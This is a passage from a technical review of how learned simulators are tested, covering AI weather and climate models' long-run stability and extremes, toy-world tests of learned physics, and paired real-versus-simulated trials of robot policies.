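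| Model | Days to blow-up | Days to loss of seasons | Days to excess fine-scale energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | over 730 | over 730 | over 730 |
| SFNO | over 730 | over 730 | over 730 |
| DLESyM | over 730 | over 730 | over 730 |
| Pangu-Weather | over 730 | 126 | over 730 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

The dates vary greatly between variables. FuXi's temperature high in the atmosphere became unstable on day 2, while its sea-level pressure remained stable for the full two years. The last column flags only excessive fine detail, so a model that blurs the weather passes.

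Pangu-Weather never became unstable but settled into a state that no longer changed with the seasons, probably because it receives no date. Aurora does receive a date, and when it was given January weather labelled as June, its simulated weather turned into June weather within days.

Aurora also recovered realistic weather from inputs full of random noise, and even from a picture of a cat. It is so stable because it pulls strange inputs back towards ordinary weather, so stability is poor evidence of accuracy. A robot simulator with the same tendency might turn a cup balanced on its rim into an upright one, and the video would still look fine however long it ran.

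Short-range accuracy is a poor guide to how a model behaves over a long run. Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora and SFNO with and without skip connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers. Removing the connections raised the one-step error by only about 11 per cent in Aurora and 5 per cent in SFNO. Yet without them, the simulated temperatures lost their seasonal cycle after as little as 8 days in the small Aurora and 78 days in the small SFNO. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) therefore recommends that developers include long runs when they choose between models, since most train on forecasts of a few days.

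### Why small scales matter

In *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023) argue that networks become unstable because they fail to learn fine detail. In their simplified test model of the atmosphere, the smallest features carried about a millionth of the power of the largest. A network can get such features wrong with almost no effect on its training loss, so training stops improving them. But small features interact with large ones in a turbulent flow, and within months the error reaches the main winds.

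A simple network trained on the simplified atmosphere and another trained on coarse weather data both forecast well at short range but produced impossible values after about 100 days. Among published models, GraphCast, FourCastNet and a version of Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps also blew up. Versions of Pangu-Weather with longer steps produced plausible-looking maps but had an error that no single map would have revealed. Over ten simulated years, their average high-altitude wind near the equator was far too strong, while the real average is close to zero.

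The remedy has three parts: a training penalty for errors in fine detail, a more accurate method of stepping forward in time, and a correction during the run. Every two simulated days, the correction adjusts the network's last layers so that the amount of fine detail matches the training average. With only the first two parts, the error still reached unphysical values by about day 60. With all three, the simplified atmosphere ran for 300,000 days, about 820 years, with realistic average winds. A version for real weather, with only three variables on a coarse grid, ran for ten years. The correction forces the match in fine detail that the paper reports at the end of that run. The realistic average winds are better evidence because nothing in the method fixes them directly.

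Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this cause universal, but their results don't support so broad a claim. They concede that GraphCast's instability may have another explanation, because its error in fine detail stays constant. Lehmann and colleagues found evidence for part of the account. In GraphCast and AIFS, excess energy appeared first at small scales and then spread to larger ones.

### The missing butterfly

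Some learned models have the opposite problem of letting small errors grow too slowly. If errors doubled every two days whatever their size, making the starting measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the useful forecast by ten doublings, or 20 days. In the real atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, so each further improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by less. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

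Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the butterfly effect. Tiny disturbances to the starting state grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size, whereas in a physics-based model they grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues attribute this failure to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a toy system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well but missed the rapid growth of disturbances. Training on the full data produced something like that growth, but made forecasts about seven times worse.

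The team found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has four published versions with different time steps. Shortening the step from 24 hours to one hour made errors grow rapidly and cut the useful forecast range from 9.3 days to 2.0. But the one-hour version also takes its own output as input 24 times as often, which could by itself explain much of the lost accuracy. The toy system gives clearer evidence, because there the team could add the fast variables without changing the time step.

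Newer models that generate ensembles have not clearly solved the problem. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared 50 forecasts from each of four such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, all from one date in June 2021. Spread grew realistically at large scales. At scales of about 400 kilometres, the ensemble from NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, began with less than a tenth of the spread of ECMWF's and remained below it. The other three began with roughly the full spread at that scale, so the test reveals little about how they would amplify a small error. These three also did not show the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones, although they had realistic amounts of energy overall. Because the study used only one start date, it provides little evidence of how often these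 problems occur.

Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Bonavita, which found that learned models struggled to keep winds and pressure in balance. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow nearly along lines of equal pressure, because the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation almost cancel. A forecast can have small errors in wind and pressure and still break this relation. Checking for this balance, like other checks against known physics, works at any run length. For a robot, a similar check is whether the gap between the gripper's fingers equals the width of the cup they hold.

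Recordings of robots also leave out fast events, such as a fingertip slipping between two frames. A simulator trained on them could respond too little to a small change in grip, so that ten rollouts with slightly different grips would have similar outcomes when ten real attempts would not. A team can test for this by moving a real cup a few millimetres between attempts and comparing the range of outcomes with the simulator's.

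### Runs of a thousand years

Learned climate models have largely overcome instability in long runs when they are given sea temperatures rather than having to predict them. *ACE2* (2024) describes a model that ran for 1,000 years with the same yearly cycle of sea temperatures, and its average climate stayed nearly identical from one century to the next. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, found that its successor, ACE2.5, was also stable, with atmospheric moisture drifting by less than 0.2 per cent in 1,000 years. At the smallest scales, ACE2.5 keeps 86 per cent of the real variation in rainfall, up from 36 per cent in ACE2, mainly because the team replaced squared error, which rewards blurring, with a loss based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

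The supplied ocean matters a great deal here because it keeps the simulated atmosphere near the right temperature at every step. In most robot simulators, the only comparable constraint is the commanded arm positions.

ACE2.5's ensemble is well calibrated for weather, with a spread-skill ratio within 4 per cent of 1 from the third day. But when McGibbon and colleagues ran the model three times over 1940 to 2025, the real global average temperature for a year fell outside the simulated range too often, so the ensemble isn't calibrated from year to year. A model that is well calibrated at one run length may therefore be poorly calibrated at another.

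A long stable run also doesn't guarantee that the next run will be stable. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports four 1,000-year runs of a related model in different climates. Three were stable. In year 506 of the fourth, water in the stratosphere fell almost to zero within a year, and the surface then warmed by 1.6 degrees in about eight years. The authors don't know why. NeuralGCM stayed stable for 40 years from only 22 of 37 starting states, according to figures that Lehmann and colleagues cite.

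*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. Six groups submitted eight AI models, trained on data up to 2014, and ran each five times from late 1978 to 2024 with observed sea temperatures. As a group, the models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional physics-based model, though some warmed too slowly. The organisers barred the models from using carbon dioxide levels as an input. Because those levels rise steadily, a network can infer the date from them and learn when past El Niños occurred, which would make a long run look accurate for the wrong reason.

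### Correcting drift, or hiding it

Physics-based climate models drift too, and modellers have three standard ways of dealing with it. The first is a control run, which holds external conditions constant so that any lasting trend is drift. Modellers can then subtract that trend from the run they care about. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) reports a 70-year control run of a learned atmosphere joined to a conventional ocean model. Its average sea level hardly moved, while sea level in the physics-based comparison model rose quickly and then slowly changed direction. A control run for a robot simulator takes very little effort, since the developer only has to command the arm to stay still for a minute and check that every cup stays where it was.

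A second method, used by seasonal forecasters, is to rerun the model for many past years, work out its average error one month ahead, two months ahead and so on, and subtract the matching error from each new forecast. If simulated cups drift left by a millimetre a second, a developer can correct a replayed run in the same way. This correction doesn't work in closed loop, because the policy has already reached for the cup in its drifted position.

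The third method, flux adjustment, corrects the model during the run. Early climate models that joined an atmosphere to an ocean often drifted because the heat leaving one did not match the amount that would keep the other stable. Modellers added a fixed amount of heat or fresh water at each location to hold the climate steady. Critics objected that this hid the models' errors, and most groups had stopped doing it by the mid-2000s, once their models stayed stable without it.

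A small example shows why the objection matters. Suppose a sea gains 10 units of heat a day and loses one unit for each degree of its temperature, so it settles at 10 degrees. A simulator that loses only half a unit per degree settles at 20. Removing 5 units a day brings it back to 10, and it then passes every test against the present climate. But if the heat gain rises to 11 units, the real sea warms to 11 degrees and the adjusted one to 12. The correction fixed the average but left the response to change twice as large as it should be, and people usually want a simulator to predict that response.

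Learned simulators contain similar corrections. *ACE* (2023) describes an early version of the ACE model that could create or destroy air. The pressure due to dry air, which should stay constant, varied by up to 150 pascals, or about 0.15 per cent, without a lasting trend. Later versions adjust the output after every step to keep the total mass of dry air constant. This is sensible, but it means that checking whether the total stays constant no longer tests the model. Developers should plot the size of the adjustment instead, since a growing adjustment means that the underlying model is drifting.

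### Vanishing cups and a drone without sensors

When a model of robot video drifts, objects blur, change shape or disappear, and arms wander from their commanded positions. To reduce this drift, Bardhan and colleagues trained Ctrl-World on its own output. The model first generates up to nine clips in a row, so that its recent frames contain its own errors, and then generates 16 alternative continuations from that point. The team scores each continuation by its visual similarity to the real recording, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.

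The tests used runs of about 11 seconds with recorded arm movements. A standard measure of visual difference fell by 14 per cent for the fixed cameras, and the new version was better in about 98 per cent of paired comparisons. People preferred its videos 174 times to 43. Both versions still got worse as runs grew longer. A simpler method, which also trains the model on its own output but without reinforcement learning, came close. It scored 0.710 against the new version's 0.721 on one similarity scale for the wrist camera, where 1 is perfect.

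The gain for judging policies is less certain, because the correlation between simulated and real results rose only from 0.796 to 0.822, over three tasks and three policies. The paper acknowledges that the reward measures appearance and includes no physical rules. Because the reward compares every continuation with the one outcome that happened, it may also train the model to generate the most likely outcome every time. Developers who need accurate probabilities should check the ensemble's spread again after such training.

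Long runs can also exceed a simulator's memory. The simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* discards its oldest frames to keep the computation manageable. If a box hides a cup for longer than the remaining frames cover, those frames contain no record of the cup or its position. The same paper reports stable video for more than ten minutes, but it scored accuracy over only 19.2 seconds, about 3 per cent of that time. The remaining minutes are evidence that the video stays coherent, which is a weaker claim than accuracy, as the earlier example of Aurora's cat showed.

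A learned simulator can still be good enough to act on for a few seconds. Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, flew a small drone down a corridor with obstacles while its policy alternated between 2.5 seconds of real sensor measurements and 5 seconds of only the world model's predictions of position and depth. The drone flew 24.7 metres in 27.9 seconds without a collision, and covered 76 per cent of the distance on predictions alone. The squared error of the predicted depth images rose from 0.030 in the first half-second to 0.048 after five seconds, and fell again when the sensors came back.

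The obstacles stood still, so the model had to track only the drone's movement. On randomly placed obstacles in simulation, a model trained on one fixed layout had about twice the prediction error of a model trained on random layouts (3.07 against 1.47). With its sensors on, the fixed-layout policy crashed in all three flights through an L-shaped corridor, where the other three policies never failed.

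### A horizon of use

The drone's designers limited the damage from drift by returning to real measurements every few seconds. A developer who can't do that needs a horizon of use, a run length beyond which nobody relies on the results. To find it, the developer needs real runs kept out of training and limits chosen before anyone looks at the curves.

Suppose a team has 300 real runs with cups. It replays the actions in the simulator and measures three things at each run length: the error in the cup's position, the amount of fine detail relative to real video, and the number of runs in which a cup has vanished, split or changed size. It decides to tolerate an error of 2 centimetres and a loss of a fifth of the detail, but no broken cups at all, which by the rule of three supports a failure rate below about 1 per cent. The numbers here are invented:

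| Run length | Position error | Error if the cup never moved | Fine detail | Runs with a broken cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 cm | 3 cm | 95% | 0 |
| 4 seconds | 1.1 cm | 6 cm | 91% | 0 |
| 6 seconds | 1.8 cm | 8 cm | 85% | 4 |
| 8 seconds | 3.5 cm | 9 cm | 78% | 11 |

The simulator's usable horizon is four seconds. At six seconds, the average error and the picture quality are still acceptable, but cups have begun to vanish. The simulator can't be used to test an eight-second task until it improves. Splitting the task into two halves, each starting from a real picture, would test each half but not whether the first leaves the cup where the second can pick it up.

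The third column gives persistence as a baseline. A second baseline shows how much the model could still improve. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) compares a learned climate model's error with a "noise floor", the difference between two runs of the reference simulator. The robotics team can estimate its own noise floor by repeating real attempts from the same starting position. If real cups end up 1 centimetre apart after four seconds, a model error of 1.1 centimetres leaves little to fix.

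A simulator can stay accurate about how often events happen for longer than it can predict a particular run. Once chaos has made the simulated and real runs diverge, position error is no longer informative, and the team should compare averages, variation and event rates with those of real runs of the same length. Climate modellers can use a simulated century in this way, even though no simulated day in it matches a real one.

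A new policy may reach unfamiliar states sooner, so the team should repeat the measurement with a few real runs of that policy. The team also shouldn't assume that a flat curve will stay flat past the longest run it has tested, since the curve for the climate model that failed in year 506 would have been flat for five centuries.

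## Tests outside the training data and tests with known rules

Safety questions tend to concern situations that are rare or absent in a simulator's training data. If one grasp in 5,000 breaks a glass, a log of 10,000 grasps contains about two breakages, which is too few to learn from, let alone to set some aside for testing. Operators also avoid dangerous actions while collecting data. A good score on ordinary recordings is therefore weak evidence that a simulator predicts accidents accurately.

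To probe these situations, researchers test a model on a class of events missing from its training data, or they train it on an artificial world whose rules they know exactly and check whether it learned those rules.

### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The test cases were the occasions in 2018 and 2020 when heat, cold or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid cell and time was counted separately, so one heatwave could produce thousands of records.

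The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every forecast range, with its widest lead at short range. The AI models forecast too few records. They also underestimated how extreme the records were, and the error grew almost in proportion to how far the new record exceeded the old one, as if their predictions had a soft cap. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolating beyond the range of their training data.

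Later work weakens that conclusion. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome can fall further short as the extremes grow, if the evaluator selects cases because they turned out extreme. Suppose such a forecast accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in temperature, and everything follows a bell curve. On days that turn out 3 standard deviations above normal, the forecast will average 2.7, a shortfall of 0.3. On days 5 above normal, the shortfall is 0.5. But a single run drawn at random from a perfect ensemble would fall short by the same amount on average, so this effect doesn't explain why HRES did better than the AI models.

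Part of the explanation is that HRES forecasts records more freely. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a paper that shares an author with the original study, compared four models on the records of 2022. These are the results for heat:

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast per record observed |
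|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally won when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, which ignores false alarms. When they used a weighted score that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer ranges. That score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, whereas someone worried about damage would want misses penalised more. They also separated the information in each forecast from its calibration, and found that the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about records. Exaggeration can't fully explain HRES's advantage on the records that occurred, though, because HRES forecast about the right number of cold and wind records and still had the smallest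 errors on them.

Zhang and colleagues tested models that issue a single forecast. They expected AI ensembles to have the same problem because these learn from the same history, but the ensembles have done well on heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted how often a heat record in 2022 was hotter than every member of an ensemble. This happened for 39 to 45 per cent of records with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, depending on the forecast range, and for 9 to 17 per cent with Google's WeatherNext 2, which uses the FGN method. Statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 per cent, so most of its misses came from calibration errors that past data could correct. The corrected ensemble still scored worse than the AI ensembles on heat extremes overall.

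Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the same physics-based one, using scores that count both misses and false alarms. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better on heat beyond the old record. They scored 55 to 62 per cent better on heat at least two local standard deviations beyond it, though that result rests on only 28 observed cases. Much of the advantage came from occasions when no record fell. For WeatherNext 2, these occasions accounted for about 99 per cent of the improvement at the record threshold, so the model was better mainly at giving low probability to records that did not happen, which is a different ability from foreseeing those that did. On wind, one of the four ensembles did worse than the physics-based one at every lead time, and two others lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at long lead times.

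The choice of reference data can also affect how models rank. Van Velthoven and colleagues found 5,129 heat records in the ERA5 reconstruction and 3,514 in ECMWF's operational estimates for the same places and times. Switching between the two sometimes reversed the ranking of models. A robotics team has the same problem if two trackers disagree on the position of a fast-moving cup, and it should check that its conclusions hold with either tracker.

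### Storms removed from the training data

A local record may be nothing new to a model trained on the whole planet, because a temperature that is unprecedented in one place may be common in another. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a cleaner test by removing strong storms from the training data everywhere. ("Gray swan" is their term for an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.) They used FourCastNet, an early weather model that is relatively cheap to train, and prepared five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

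- all the data;
- the data without any moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly the Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the samples;
- a control set of the same reduced size that keeps every strong cyclone;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained 25 networks, five on each set from different random starting parameters, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each network made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting states.

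The networks trained on all the data and those trained on the control set followed the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The networks that had never seen a strong cyclone forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms fell below 970. When Sun and colleagues started these networks from a storm that was already strong, they forecast that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for five days. Like the simulators that had never learned that the table slopes, these networks agreed with each other on a wrong forecast.

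Ordinary tests did not reveal the fault, because the networks scored about the same as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

Training examples from other regions helped if the physics was similar. Networks trained on strong cyclones only from other oceans forecast an ocean's Category 5 storms much better than networks trained without any strong cyclones. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, they matched the networks trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure were in every training set but did not help. Those storms draw their energy from a different source, and their winds relate differently to pressure. Similarly, a simulator might learn about dropped glasses from videos of dropped mugs but not from videos of glass cracking in an oven.

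Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, used this idea to explain a surprising success. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the highest figure in the training data was 33. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast a peak above 50 millimetres, while FuXi stayed below 33. The training data contained many similar storms with at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the team found evidence that the models had learned from those, which they call translocation. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. Their explanation is less certain than the cyclone study's because they did not retrain the models without the similar storms.

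### Why hurricane forecasts are good anyway

AI models now produce some of the best hurricane forecasts. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model whose forecasts the US National Hurricane Center already uses. On storms of 2023 and 2024, its average error in position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, against 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. Its forecasts of wind strength three days ahead were 3.75 knots closer than those of a specialised American physics-based model. It also scored 0.5 on the standard index for forecasts of sudden strengthening, against just under 0.3 for the best earlier models. The index is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses.

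These results don't conflict with the withheld-cyclone experiment. The test storms were new, but the model had trained on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, including many strong ones, alongside the usual weather data. Alet and colleagues credit the model's success with extremes to this extra data and to training on probabilities instead of averages. A robotics team could add similar data by staging and recording drops, slips and collisions, but that helps only with accidents the team thinks of and can afford to stage.

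A cyclone's position is also easier to forecast than its strength, because the large-scale winds that steer it are not themselves rare. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN forecast position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN made peak winds too weak, and ECMWF's ensemble came closer. Unusual paths can be hard to forecast too. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather forecast paths better than physics-based models overall but did poorly on rare storms that turned abruptly.

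In the 2025 study, Sun and colleagues also checked the balance between wind and pressure, which in a cyclone includes the effect of the storm's own rotation. FourCastNet's storms broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The networks trained on all the data broke it about as badly as those trained without strong cyclones, though they forecast the storms far better. A model can therefore break a physical rule and still be useful, and correcting the balance might not have made up for the lack of strong cyclones in the training data. Forecasts with similar errors can also differ in physical structure. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of 820 extreme events, includes two forecasts of one cyclone whose errors differ by at most 10 per cent on each of 15 measures, but whose scores for physical structure differ by 9.5 points.

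### Collisions, taxis and planets

In an artificial world, researchers know exactly what rules a model should learn, which they don't for the real atmosphere. Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simple collisions in such a world and found that the models imitated similar training cases instead of learning the physical laws.

A model that has learned a physical law and one that copies the nearest training example differ only outside the range of the training data. If a moving ball hits an identical ball at rest head-on and no energy is lost, the first stops and the second leaves at the same speed. Suppose the training videos show speeds of 1 to 4 metres a second, and the test uses 6. A model that had learned the law would show the second ball leaving at 6 metres a second. A model that copied the nearest example would show it leaving at about 4, and the video would still look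 natural.

Checks for visible violations would miss this error. *WorldModelBench* (2025) scores videos on five laws: objects stay still unless something moves them, keep their shape, don't pass through one another and don't float, and liquids flow naturally. A ball that leaves too slowly breaks none of these laws. Newer video models may do better on collisions than those of 2024, but most current models failed to reproduce the odds in CaliBench, the 2026 test with dice and pegs, which also has known rules. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models capture regularities that go along with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws.

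In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained language models on sequences of turns from taxi journeys in Manhattan, without showing them a map. The models became good at planning routes. But when the team reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions, it looked little like Manhattan, and route planning broke down when the team forced detours.

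To detect such faults, the team checked whether a network tracked where the taxi was. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination ahead, the network should allow the same turns from there, and if they end at different intersections, the turns it allows should differ wherever the streets do. Checking only one predicted turn at a time seldom reveals these failures, because many intersections allow the same turns. The same test would suit a robot simulator. If an arm brings a cup to the same spot by two different paths and everything has come to rest, the simulator should predict the same future for both, apart from chance, and a team can check this without any real trials.

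*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi test with networks of 48 layers instead of 12 and found that the deeper networks performed substantially better, so the earlier result is not a permanent limit of such networks. It also chose journeys that required planning no further ahead than those in training, because a network with a correct map may still produce an impossible route if it plans badly. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the same streets to test networks that learn to predict several steps at once.

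Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, moved from streets to planets. They trained a network on orbits, which it learned to predict accurately. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the force on a planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance:

$$F=\frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

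If the network had used this law to predict orbits, it should have needed few examples to apply it. But when the team searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces, the result was nonsensical.

A model that hasn't learned Newton's law of gravity can still forecast the paths of undisturbed planets, because a planet's past positions determine its ellipse. Kepler described these ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The law becomes necessary when something intervenes, such as a spacecraft firing its engine, because earlier orbits don't show what happens next. A robot likewise intervenes at every step.

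Modest changes to the network can repair this failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) added general assumptions to the same kind of network, for instance that nearby positions should have similar internal representations and that the next position depends mainly on the last few. With these assumptions, the network learned Newton's model without being given the law. How much history the network received determined which kind of model it learned. The researchers could check the result against a known law, but a developer modelling a kitchen has no such formula.

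### WorldModelGym

*WorldModelGym*, a 2026 benchmark from the AI company Reka, extends this kind of testing to agents that act. It starts from an assumption that most uses of a simulator depend on, that the same actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes in the model as in the reference environment. Neither of the two scoring methods Reka has described compares these distributions directly.

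In one, a fixed policy acts in the reference environment but sees only the pictures that the world model predicts. The score is the policy's reward with predicted pictures divided by its reward with real ones. If it earns 150 points with predicted pictures and 200 with real ones, the score is 75 per cent. In a random environment, a good model may predict a possible future that differs from the one that occurs, so the benchmark gives the model real observations to continue from at set intervals. The drone that flew for five seconds at a time on predictions alone faced a similar test in a space with walls.

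The other version is a multiple-choice test. The world model receives a starting situation and five sequences of actions, and the benchmark selects the sequence for which the model predicts the most reward. Reka has already run all five in the reference environment, so it can calculate the regret:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{\text{best reward}-\text{reward of the chosen sequence}}{\text{best reward}-\text{worst reward}}$$

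In one task, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33 points. A model that leads to choosing the second-best sequence has a regret of $348/587$, or 0.59. A model can lead to the right choice by luck, so Reka separately records the error in the model's predicted rewards. The test takes little computing, but it is open-loop, and Reka acknowledges that it doesn't capture the long closed-loop runs an agent would face in use.

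A model can also have low regret and still mispredict the spread of outcomes. Suppose one sequence of actions earns 100 points every time, and another earns 0 or 220 with equal chances. A model that predicted a steady 110 for the second would choose the sequence with the higher average and have no regret, but it would miss that the sequence fails half the time. The benchmark's reference environments are software, including Atari games and simulated robot arms, so comparing the spreads directly would be practical. With 400 runs of the same actions in both the model and the reference environment, two failure rates near one half would typically differ by about 3.5 percentage points through chance, so a real difference of 10 percentage points would stand out. As with PrimeSim and LIBERO, though, even a perfect match would be only indirect evidence about the real world.

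### Only the rules a use depends on

A developer can reply that no simulator needs every rule. Grimm and colleagues formalize this point as value equivalence, and the experiments support it. The networks trained without strong cyclones would have worked almost as well for someone who wanted only cyclone paths, and a taxi firm whose drivers never left the planned route might never notice that the map was incoherent.

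The reply holds if the developer can list in advance the situations the simulator will face. That is difficult in safety work, where the situations of interest are unexpected events, such as a person reaching across the table, a motor stalling, or the cup turning out to be full. It is harder still in training, because the situations that arise change as the policy changes. A developer who relies on the reply should therefore state which rules the simulator's intended use depends on and test those rules, including under interruptions like the taxi detours.

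Passing a test in a toy world is weak evidence that a model will be accurate in the real one. Two balls colliding on an empty surface follow a simple law, and the video shows everything needed to apply it. Whether a cup slips from a robot's gripper depends on friction, wear on the gripper and the weight of the cup's contents, most of which cameras don't record. A network that predicts the collisions correctly shows that its design can learn a simple law from clean, complete data. A failure is somewhat more informative, because a network that can't learn how two balls collide is unlikely to have learned how objects behave in a kitchen. But the later taxi and orbit studies show that a failure may be specific to one design rather than common to learned models.

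A team can also test a simulator without a toy world by withholding a class of real events from its training data. A robotics team could remove every grasp by the rim, train a simulator on the rest, and compare its predictions with real rim grasps. But the team must control all the training data. Sun and colleagues had to train each of their 25 networks from scratch, which took about a week per network on four graphics processors, or about 700 processor-days. Few teams could train a large video generator from scratch, and a team that starts with one already trained on internet video can't know how many rim grasps that video included. Accurate predictions would then be evidence of translocation at best, which is still useful if the accidents the team fears also appear in the internet video.

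## Paired trials: the same robot policies in simulation and in reality

To test whether a simulator can show which of several robot policies is best, a team can run every policy both on the real robot and in the simulator, starting from the same scenes, and compare the results. These paired trials cover more than a test on withheld data about storms or colliding balls, because they also include how a policy reacts to generated images and how people or programs judge the finished videos.

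The team first picks policies that differ in quality, often by saving one policy at several stages of its training. It lays out a scene, records the first picture from each camera, and lets the real robot attempt the task. It then starts a run in the simulator from the same pictures and instruction. The two runs can diverge after that because the policy sees real images in one and generated images in the other. Repeating this for many scenes gives a real success rate $J$ and a simulated one $\hat{J}$ for each policy.

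Without matched scenes, one set of trials might contain more heavy cups than the other. Matching doesn't remove all chance, because a real robot that attempts the same scene twice may succeed only once. Even a perfect simulator's results would therefore differ from some of the real runs.

### Two measures of agreement

Most studies report the Pearson correlation between real and simulated success rates:

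$$r=\frac{\sum_i (J_i-\bar{J})(\hat{J}_i-\bar{\hat{J}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (J_i-\bar{J})^2\,\sum_i (\hat{J}_i-\bar{\hat{J}})^2}}$$

The sums run over the policies, and a bar marks an average. The correlation is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, even if the simulated rates are far from the real ones.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Xuanlin Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures errors of order. For each policy, the evaluator looks for other policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and notes the largest real gap among them (or zero if there are none). The MMRV is the average of these gaps over the $n$ policies:

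$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|J_i-J_j|\;\mathbb{1}\{(\hat{J}_i<\hat{J}_j)\neq(J_i<J_j)\}$$

A score of zero means the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as the real trials. Each swapped pair raises the score, slightly if the two policies are almost equally good and by a lot if one is good and the other bad.

A small invented case shows how both measures can mislead:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
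|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 55% |
| C | 30% | 20% |

The correlation is 0.86. Only A and B are in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.2. A and B each contribute 0.2 and C contributes nothing, so the MMRV is 0.13. A team that kept the policy with the highest simulated score would choose B, whose real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than A's, even though both metrics look good.

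The correlation and the MMRV also depend on which policies the team includes. If it added three policies that succeed 5 per cent of the time in both settings, the correlation would rise to 0.96 and the MMRV would fall to 0.07, but the team would still choose B. An MMRV also needs a baseline. A simulator that gave A, B and C the same success rate would have an MMRV of 0.23, so 0.13 is a small improvement on a simulator that cannot distinguish the policies. If the real success rates of a set of policies are all within 6 percentage points of one another, no simulator can have an MMRV above 0.06.

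### The Veo trials

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, from December 2025, may still report the largest published set of trials comparing a video model with real robots. A two-armed robot attempted five table-top tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The team compared eight versions of one policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They varied the positions of objects, the clutter around them and the wording of the instructions, some of which contained spelling mistakes or were in other languages.

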